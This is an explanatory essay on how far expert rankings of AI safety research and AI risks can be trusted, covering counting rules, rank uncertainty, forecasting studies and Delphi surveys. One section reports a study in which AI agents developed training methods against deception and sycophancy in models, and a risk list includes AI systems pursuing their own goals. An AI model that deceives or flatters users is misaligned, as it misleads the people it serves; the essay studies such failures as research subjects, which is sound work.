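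People may also favour the field they work in. O'Brien and colleagues began by inviting first authors of important papers in each area, then asked respondents to rate the subjects they knew best. They hoped this would spread any bias evenly across the areas, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. The bias seems to have been either uneven or not very strong, since respondents who chose deep-learning theory rated the importance of areas within it between 2.00 and 2.67.

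### How the counting rule can pick the winner

Even if everyone rates everything, three common counting rules can pick three different winners. In this invented example, five people rate four measures from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Mean | Top-three votes | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 5 | 1 |
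| Chip security | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 |

Audits have the highest mean. If each person instead votes for their three favourite measures, incident reporting wins because it is the only one nobody puts last. If the analyst compares the measures two at a time and counts how many people prefer each (pairwise majority), chip security wins because Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer it to every alternative.

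None of these rules is correct for every purpose. A mean reflects how strongly people feel, but it is reliable only if they use the scale in the same way. Pairwise majority avoids that problem by using only the order in which each person ranks the options, so it doesn't count how strongly Dev and Eva oppose chip security. Top-three votes favour measures that almost everyone can accept, which may suit a government that needs broad support. A survey team should choose its rule before seeing the answers and report whether other rules change the winner. Pairwise majority would be of little use for comparing the top two areas in the research-priorities survey, because at most three people can have rated the importance of both.

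### Ranges and tiers

A team can publish a range of plausible ranks for each item. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe how to calculate one:

1. Take one area and calculate the difference between its score and that of every other area, with a margin of error for each difference.
2. Count the areas that clearly score higher. If there are ten, the area can't rank better than 11th.
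3. Count the areas that clearly score lower. If there are 40 out of 76, it can't rank worse than 36th.

The area's range is then 11th to 36th. With 75 comparisons, some differences would look clear by chance, so the margins have to be wide enough that all the comparisons hold at once with 95% confidence. In Chetverikov and colleagues' example from the international PISA school tests, the United Kingdom's true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

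The order in a ranking can be uncertain even when there are real differences between the items. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter found that live birth rates differed substantially among 52 British clinics, but that the clinics' ranks were very uncertain. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) explains that mistakes in the order are especially likely when the true values are close together.

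The standard method for calculating ranges relies on approximations that work for large samples, so it would be unreliable for areas with three or four raters. If each respondent votes for a single item, Chetverikov and colleagues give a method that works for samples of any size. Suppose 12 people vote for monitoring and 7 for audits. If the two were equally popular, each of those 19 votes would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of at least 12 votes for monitoring would be:

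(1/2¹⁹) × [C(19,12) + C(19,13) + … + C(19,19)] ≈ 0.18

Here C(19,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 voters from 19. A lead this large would occur by chance 18% of the time, so the vote is too close to show which item more specialists prefer. The full method also corrects for the number of pairs compared.

Most readers will find tiers easier to use than ranges. England's school performance tables included 95% confidence intervals, but Leckie and Goldstein write in *Understanding Uncertainty in School League Tables* (2011) that users find statistical uncertainty hard to understand. A survey team could define the top tier as every area it can't confidently exclude from the top ten. That tier would contain at least ten areas, and usually more. Tiers do make two areas on either side of a boundary look further apart than they are, but publishing the scores and ranges in an appendix would let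 readers check how close each area was to a boundary.

### Forced choices and a common core

Best-worst scaling avoids some of the problems with rating scales. Respondents see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. Suppose someone chooses monitoring as the most important of four areas and loss-landscape analysis as the least important, with debate and hacking evaluations in between. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving open only the one between debate and hacking evaluations. As *You are an expert annotator* (2024) describes, the usual score is:

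score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

An area shown eight times and chosen as best five times and worst once scores (5 − 1) / 8, or 0.5. Everyone must choose one best and one worst area, which makes them set priorities and removes differences between lenient and strict raters.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale with the same total number of answers. They tested it on judgments of how positive or negative words and phrases are, which most people can make easily. The method might work less well for research areas that few respondents know. Best-worst scores also only compare items with each other, so a high score could go to the best of several useless measures. A survey could add a simple rating to check whether respondents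 think an item is worth funding at all.

Rankings would also improve if every respondent rated a common set of items as well as those in their own specialism. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that each category would take about ten minutes, so rating all 20 would have taken over three hours. Ten carefully chosen areas might take 20 minutes and would allow direct comparisons between categories. The shared ratings would also show which respondents were unusually generous. Using that information to adjust everyone's other scores is riskier, because people differ in more complicated ways than being lenient or strict. Wang and Shah quote the chair of a machine-learning conference who tried such adjustments and "generally found it significantly harmful".

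Health researchers have often asked experts to score a shared list of ideas. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, studied how many experts this method needs. They took the scores that 91 experts had given 205 ideas for research on newborn health, repeatedly drew random groups of experts, and compared each group's top 20 ideas with the full group's top 20. Groups of 15 typically matched 12 of the 20, and groups of 55 matched 15, compared with about two expected by chance.

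The order produced by 45 experts already had a correlation of 0.95 with the full order, so a ranking can be very stable as a whole even when about a quarter of its top 20 changes from sample to sample. The ranking also depended on the mix of experts. Experts in high-income countries and those in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas, although both groups ranked the same idea first.

Fifty-three respondents may still be too few for the research-priorities survey. In the health exercise, all the experts received the whole list, though they could leave questions blank. In the research-priorities survey, each area had about five raters on average and 16 at most. Yoshida and colleagues also couldn't test whether experts who declined to take part would have changed the result.

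Publishing uncertainty is practical even for a small survey. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which used 42 experts' scores of research ideas, reports 95% confidence intervals with its results.

### The preference for evaluation over theory

O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They acknowledge that 53 respondents are too few to represent the field reliably, that academics in machine learning may have favoured topics popular in their discipline, and that a two-year, $10 million investment suits some research better than others. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. The survey closed in March 2025, before many of today's AI systems existed.

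These caveats are hard to reconcile with some of their policy advice. They suggest that the US Congress and federal agencies consider funding the most promising areas directly, and cite "strong expert consensus" for a group of projects that includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But only three or four people rated each of the evaluations that ranked in the top five.

The broad preference for evaluation and monitoring over theory is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on any one area. Between 14 and 16 people rated each of the five areas in the category on the science of AI evaluation, and 10 to 12 rated each of the six in the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety. Every evaluation area ranks above every theory area. The lowest promise score among the evaluation areas is 15.45, and the highest among the theory areas is 13.06. If one of the 12 raters of that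 top theory area had rated its importance 5 instead of 1, its score would have risen only to 14.2.

The size of the preference for evaluation over theory is less certain. The categories had different raters, and tractability accounts for much of the gap. Averaged across the areas in each category, evaluation leads theory by about 1.0 point on tractability but only 0.6 on importance, so the gap might shrink if the question allowed ten years instead of two. Verifiably safe AI averaged 3.92 for importance, but opinions were sharply divided between strong support and strong opposition. Respondents also did not reject theory in general, since the theoretical foundations of evaluation ranked 24th, with an importance rating of 4.07.

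A second pattern looks fairly robust. Respondents considered several kinds of security work, such as protecting models from theft and securing supply chains, important but hard to advance with $10 million. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in security. A lenient respondent would tend to raise both ratings, so differences in how people use the scale affect this gap less than they affect a rank. But each of these areas had only four to seven raters, and many of them probably rated several areas.

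In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues say the promising directions centre on early warning and monitoring of AI risks. The data support that kind of broad summary much better than they support the order of the top five.

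## Can experts tell in advance which measures will work?

Even a statistically robust ranking can be a poor guide if its respondents can't tell which measures will work. In other fields, researchers have tested this ability by asking experts to forecast the results of trials. Several studies from 2026 offer related evidence about AI research.

### Severity, effect and marginal benefit

A priority list can rank risks by severity, by how much a given effort would reduce them, or by marginal benefit, meaning how much one more dollar or law would add to existing efforts.

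Suppose loss of control over AI systems has an expected harm of 100 and AI-assisted fraud an expected harm of 40, in the same units. Suppose also that a $10 million programme would cut the harm from loss of control by 1%, or 1 unit, while a programme against fraud with the same cost would cut the harm from fraud by 10%, or 4 units. The money would prevent four times as much harm if spent on fraud, even though the expected harm from loss of control is 2.5 times as large.

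Now suppose banks have already spent that $10 million on fraud. The easy defences are in place, so the next $10 million would cut the remaining 36 units of harm by only 2%, or about 0.7 units. If nobody has funded the programme on loss of control, that programme is the better use of the money.

A vaccination trial shows that a sensible measure can add nothing to the effect of another. Its organisers offered some customers of the American pharmacy chain CVS free rides to and from their vaccination appointments. According to *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, the rides had no benefit beyond that of text-message reminders. Experts rating rides and reminders separately could reasonably have put both near the top of a list.

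In the research-priorities survey, respondents rated tractability by considering what extra funding would achieve. Those ratings come closer to measuring marginal benefit than ratings of importance do, but they are still forecasts.

### Experts forecast the effects of incentives

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic economists and psychologists to forecast how well 15 incentives would motivate people. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, with about 550 workers in each, and the instructions differed in only one paragraph. Some versions paid workers for every 100 points, while others used methods such as comparing them with their peers. The experts saw the results of three versions and forecast the average score in the other 15.

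The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging even five experts' forecasts was a large improvement over relying on one.

DellaVigna and Pope found that full professors were, if anything, less accurate forecasters than assistant professors. Highly cited experts did no better than others, although the experts had expected them to. Experts who had worked on the topic behind an incentive did not forecast its effect more accurately either. A forecaster's accuracy on other incentives in the same experiment was a better guide, but mainly for non-experts.

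For a practitioner ranking, the order matters more than the exact scores. On average, an individual expert's ordering of the incentives had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order. If the forecasts and results are roughly bell-shaped, such an expert would put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The order from the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.83, which on the same assumption means about 82% of pairs in the right order.

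Students and online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the experts but ordered the incentives equally well. The order from the online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts. This may not carry over to AI policy, because most people would find it much harder to imagine how a rule on chip security would change what developers do than to imagine pressing keys for a small payment.

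*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the economists' forecasts with a rule that ignores psychology. The rule draws straight lines between the three results the economists had seen and assumes that workers care only about the money they expect to earn for themselves. Its errors were about the same size as the economists'. Bowen scored each forecast separately, and their average would have done better, but the comparison suggests that a single expert's knowledge added little to the three known results.

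### Forecasts of the gym trial

A team led by the psychologist Angela Duckworth and the behavioural economist Katy Milkman ran a harder test, assigning 61,293 gym members to one of 53 programmes for encouraging exercise or to a comparison group. Collins reports in *Megastudy scepticism* that the comparison group went to the gym an average of 1.48 times a week, and that 24 of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase of 0.14 to 0.40 weekly visits. The best programme gave people a small reward for returning after a missed workout.

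*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) concludes that behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople failed to predict which programmes would work best.

Bowen also analysed the practitioners' forecasts from the gym trial and forecasts from two other sets of trials. Experts overestimated the effects in all three.

| Trials | Forecasters | Average effect forecast | Average effect found |
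|---|---|---|---|
| 53 programmes to increase gym visits | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About 0.17 extra visits a week |
| 22 text-message programmes to encourage flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 extra vaccinations per 100 people |
| 126 trials of small policy changes by two US "nudge units" | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |

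In each case, someone who predicted that every intervention would have no effect would have had a smaller squared error than the typical expert. But squared error is a weak measure of how well experts can rank interventions, because an expert who predicts three times the true effect for each one still orders them perfectly, while a prediction of no effect for all of them gives no order.

Overestimates do more damage when a policymaker compares an item on the list with something outside it. Bowen describes a study in which policymakers supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented. Their support shifted back towards the tax when they learned how little the nudge would achieve.

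Experience reduced overestimation only a little, if at all. In the nudge-unit trials, behavioural scientists who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points on average. Novices overestimated them by about 3.6 points, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

People also misjudge projects they run themselves. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports forecasts from 740 trial leaders, who gave the probability that their own trial would succeed on its main outcome. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same as they would have got by always answering 50%. Only 16.7% of those approached took part, so the result may not hold for all trial leaders. Still, the participants were judging work they knew well, as AI safety researchers do when they rate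 their own field, and that knowledge did not make the trial forecasts accurate.

*Forecasting Social Science*, a later and much broader analysis, is more encouraging about average forecasts. It covers all 100 projects posted on an online forecasting platform from 2020 to 2024, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people.

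The gym trial may have been unusually hard to predict, because many programmes had similar effects and chance probably decided part of their final order. Together, the studies suggest that averaging many forecasts usually helps to separate stronger measures from weaker ones. It is much less reliable for choosing the best of several similar measures, or for estimating how much good a measure will do.

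### Do AI safety researchers agree on good research?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how AI safety researchers judge research proposals. To build a set of expert preferences for testing AI models, they first had to find out how much experts agreed. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

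Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair and found 49% agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in less than a fifth of judgments.

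Baig and colleagues' final set of 92 pairs includes only those in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that person's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% therefore applies to choices that one expert found fairly easy. Choosing between adjacent items in a published ranking is more like the choices Baig and colleagues removed. The research-priorities survey had about five raters per area, and if individual judgments agree no more often than coin tosses, an average of five may be mostly noise.

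Broad research areas may be easier to compare than these proposals, which all came from the same AI model. The researchers also worked quickly. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that Baig and colleagues compared AI models with expert preferences, not with research results. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones produced more useful findings.

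Carrying out ideas can change how they compare. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, without knowing who had written each one. The advantage of the models' ideas disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

### When AI agents tested more ideas than people could

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured how well training methods reduced bad behaviour in AI models. It covered ten kinds of behaviour that existing tests can detect, including deception and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, were asked to propose methods. They had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test it. They produced 30 ideas,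 covering seven of the ten behaviours.

Chen and colleagues used each idea to train a small AI model, then measured how much of the gap between its original test scores and perfect scores the training had closed. They also gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to work on each failure. The agents could propose a method, see its score and try again.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

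This doesn't mean that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one, because the agents' result for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts, while people had submitted about four ideas. Even if all 154 came from the same pool, with no difference in quality between human and AI ideas, the agents would have a 97% chance (150/154) of producing the best idea for any one failure and about an 83% chance of doing so for all seven.

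The best of many attempts also tends to look better than it is, because luck usually helped it come out on top. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, since people couldn't revise their ideas. They also note that their volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

The results are more informative about how well people can judge an untested idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method had to improve the model on every one of several tests to score above zero. But the experienced researchers who submitted these ideas presumably expected them to work.

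Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers' choice of direction didn't seem to help. But the agents in both groups had first read the published literature, so they had already benefited from other people's ideas.

In a different study, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to design experiments for eight AI development tasks, while an AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best AI model tested under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, though the uncertainty is large (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37). Most of the tasks seem to have been about AI development in general rather than safety. Both people and models were also improving their work as results came in, which is a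 different skill from picking the right measure beforehand.

For problems with quick and trustworthy tests, these findings support trying many ideas instead of funding only the favourites. Experts can still help choose what to test. The organisers of the flu vaccination trial say they received more than 30 designs and chose nine, partly by forecasting their impact (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). The chosen designs contained 22 text-message programmes, all of which increased vaccination. But nobody tested the rejected designs, so we can't tell whether the organisers picked the best ones.

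### Facts and values in expert advice

Experts can agree completely about what each measure would do and still disagree about which to choose. Suppose a government can introduce only one of two measures. The experts all think that identity checks for users of powerful AI models would prevent 30 deaths a year at a cost of $600 million, and that a hotline for reporting dangerous AI behaviour would prevent 10 deaths a year at a cost of $50 million.

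Identity checks would prevent 20 more deaths than the hotline for an extra $550 million, or $27.5 million per additional death prevented. Someone willing to spend more than that to prevent a death should choose the checks, and anyone else should choose the hotline. The checks would also end anonymous use of these models, and someone has to decide how much that freedom is worth.

An engineer may know better than anyone how many deaths the checks would prevent, but that gives the engineer no special standing to decide how to weigh deaths against liberty or cost. In a democracy, that decision belongs to the public and its representatives. Experts can still point out consequences that others would miss, such as users moving to models with no checks.

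A survey's wording can hide a choice of this kind. The research-priorities survey set two thresholds for severe harm, 100 deaths and $10 billion. If these are equally serious, each death counts as much as $100 million. Some respondents might have chosen a very different figure, but readers can't tell this from the published importance scores.

The discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of why experts disagree. They used an AI model to help classify the causes:

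- 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations;
- 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, or combining them differently;
- 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal;
- 9% came from one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work.

Clearer writing and a literature search could resolve many disagreements of the last two kinds, and new experiments could resolve some of the factual ones. More evidence won't necessarily settle how much weight novelty should get relative to importance. These weights concern the quality of research, not lives or freedom, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often moral values divide experts. Values may matter more when people rank laws, which often help some groups at the expense of others.

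Survey teams could ask experts to estimate each measure's effects on deaths, costs and privacy, and let officials decide how much weight to give each effect. Value judgments would still affect the survey, because someone has to choose which effects to include. But officials could change the weights and see whether the ranking changed, which they can't do with a single score for importance.

### When nobody can run a trial

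Defenders of practitioner rankings can argue that for many policies, expert judgment is the best evidence available. Duckworth and Milkman, who strongly favour large trials, acknowledge that researchers can assign people to different messages or payments more easily than to different laws. They add that many of the most effective policies may be impossible to test this way, such as carbon taxes and international treaties in climate policy. The same is probably true of liability rules for AI companies or an agreement between the United States and China.

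A government that ignores practitioners still has to rely on someone's judgment. Officials and lobbyists have no trial results either, and many of them know less about the technology. The forecasting studies give some support for consulting practitioners, since the average expert forecast usually contained useful information.

Behavioural scientists greatly overestimated how well interventions would work, even though they could learn from many earlier trials. AI safety practitioners have far fewer results to learn from when they judge a new law. Their advice is probably more reliable on technical matters they deal with directly, such as whether an auditor could find a hidden flaw in a model, than on how companies or foreign governments would respond to a treaty.

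Even the best available evidence can be weak. It may justify a pilot scheme or an easily reversed rule, but not an expensive permanent programme. Researchers can check how much practitioners' special knowledge contributes to a ranking by giving the same list of measures to well-informed people outside the field. If the outsiders rank the measures in the same order, the ranking may reflect general reasoning that officials could have done themselves.

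Governments can also test parts of a policy when they can't test all of it. A regulator planning to require audits could take 200 AI products already in use, audit 100 chosen at random, and count the serious incidents involving each group over the next year. If practitioners recorded their forecasts beforehand, the regulator would learn how well the audits worked and how far to trust the same people's advice on measures it can't test.

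## Does a Delphi process make expert priorities more accurate?

Most practitioner rankings record people's first answers. A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds. Participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Policymakers often receive the result as a "consensus", which sounds more authoritative than an average, but it is more accurate only if the revisions bring the group closer to the truth.

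### How the method works

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s as an alternative to committee meetings. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) sought the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" between them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. After each round, the experts learn the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the organisers invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer.

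Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features, each aimed at a fault of ordinary meetings:

- Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people. Dalkey notes that how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know.
- Controlled feedback, usually a short summary of the last round, cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests instead of the problem.
- A statistical summary, such as the median of the final answers, reduces pressure to conform, because nobody has to agree for the group to have an answer.

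None of these features removes a bias that most of the panel had at the start. Suppose the true chance of some AI accident is 5%, but five experts have read a report that put it at 20%. They first answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60%. After seeing the median of 20%, they answer 18%, 19%, 20%, 22% and 30%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 12, but the median is still 20%, four times the true figure, and the two experts who began closest to the truth have moved away from it.

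Panelists also still face some pressure to agree. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that panelists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise, and that agreement within the group seems to sway people strongly. Asking only the outliers to defend their answers probably adds to this pressure, since they can avoid writing a defence by moving towards the median. Organisers can prevent that by asking everyone for reasons.

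### The record on accuracy

Dalkey's team tested Delphi in 1968, mostly on university students, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered half of 20 questions by discussion and the other half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, one would be closer on at least 13 questions about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself.

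In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw a summary of the group's answers and answered again. The group's median became more accurate on eight questions, less accurate on four and stayed the same on eight. The participants then discussed the questions in small groups, which improved nine medians and worsened eight. Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators, and groups that could use any method were more accurate on two.

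In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also written for RAND, Harold Sackman judged the method against the standards of experimental research and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal way to generate ideas.

The main review of the evidence came 25 years later. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions:

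| Delphi compared with | Delphi did better | The alternative did better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers, as an ordinary survey does | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. So Delphi's benefit may come from having any sensible structure, and policymakers needn't prefer a Delphi study to another well-run structured procedure.

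These counts also don't measure the size of the improvements. Across 287 questions in Dalkey's experiments, the group answers were only slightly more accurate overall in the second round than in the first. Most of the obvious improvement was in individuals who had started far from the median and moved towards it.

According to *BARD* (2020), Rowe and Wright's review found gains at least for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, but nobody had tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems. An accompanying editorial, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that validation studies were few and often left out the experimental conditions. This makes it hard to know which part of the method helps, or when.

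Individual success stories are weak evidence that Delphi improves accuracy, because companies are more likely to publicise accurate forecasts than failed ones. McKiernan (2007), for example, repeats a claim that Delphi predicted two years of a new product's sales to within 4–5%, compared with errors of 10–15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". That seems too strict for short-term forecasts, where Delphi has usually been more accurate than a plain average. The rule is sensible for a list of priorities, though, because the evidence doesn't show whether Delphi also improves judgments about which AI risk matters most.

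### Towards the truth or towards the majority?

Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from both the group's median and the truth. Everyone is drawn toward the median, but people with good first answers may hold to them more firmly. Later experiments on social influence found much the same pattern. This improves accuracy only if people who are right tend to know it.

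On almanac questions, people often have some idea of how much they know. Dalkey found that panelists' combined ratings of their own competence on a question were a meaningful indicator of the group's accuracy. Self-ratings may be a much worse guide on AI catastrophe, where experts get little feedback.

Agreement is also only a weak sign of accuracy. In Dalkey's experiments, groups tended to be further from the truth on questions where their first-round answers were more spread out, but the correlation was only 0.26. The errors were larger than chance variation in the answers could explain, so Dalkey concluded that the answers contained an appreciable bias.

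After the first round, agreement is even weaker evidence, because panelists have seen the median and moved towards it. A Delphi report should publish the first-round answers along with the final ones. If the median moved because panelists gave a good reason, readers can judge that reason. The group has learned little if the spread shrank but the median stayed the same.

### The 272-expert Delphi

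The largest Delphi study of AI risks so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham, Noetel and many co-authors, including most of the panelists. It ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

The team recruited experts through emails to people in its own database, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form, and outreach through professional networks. It could track response rates only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part. The remaining 109 or so participants, about 40% of the panel, apparently came through the other two.

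Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. These groups are far larger than the three or four people behind some scores in the research-priorities survey, but a similar problem remains because different people rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas.

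For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This format lets people express uncertainty, which a single rating hides. Suppose someone gives the levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5 is:

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

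Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, their colleagues' anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of the comments. Some replied to each other's arguments, which they couldn't have done in an ordinary survey. One expert thought colleagues had overlooked the "proactive role that users play" in producing toxic content.

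The paper does not report how much ratings changed between rounds, although the team has published its data. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the exchange changed anyone's mind or whether a single round would have given nearly the same results. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

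### Five risks within 0.05 points

These risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing respondents at random from the panel and recalculating the result.

| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
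| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the top five means very little, because first and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points in mean severity. If every expert who rated false information had moved five of their 100 points up one severity level, it would have tied with the top three.

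Mean severity can also hide the difference between a certain moderate harm and a possible disaster. On the study's scale, "substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths and "catastrophic" means more than a million. A risk certain to cause substantial harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The first would kill fewer than 100 people, while the second would kill more than 500,000 on average.

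Ranking by the chance of catastrophe changes which risks make the top five. False information would drop to seventh or lower, because governance failure (about 14%) and AI systems pursuing their own goals (about 17%) both have a higher chance. The project's website uses this order by default. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* wrongly describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", when nobody chose a single level. A figure of 20% could mean that every expert saw a one-in-five chance, or that a fifth of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out.

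The study also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of them chose this risk, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their expertise because those risks come easily to mind, or because they care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, whose definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. Neither is among the scale's ten types of harm, so a government concerned about them shouldn't treat overreliance's twentieth place as a reason to ignore them.

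Experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, with more than 60% (main text) or more than 50% (supplement) matching it exactly. It applied no such test to severity, and experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so it would be wrong to call the severity ranking an expert consensus.

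### What "18 of 24" means

In the study's best-known result, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The definition of "catastrophe" covers much more than the mass death readers may expect. A risk counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a comparable intangible harm, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The death and financial thresholds match only if one death is treated as equivalent to $100,000. In the research-priorities survey, the equivalent figure was $100 million, a thousand times as much.

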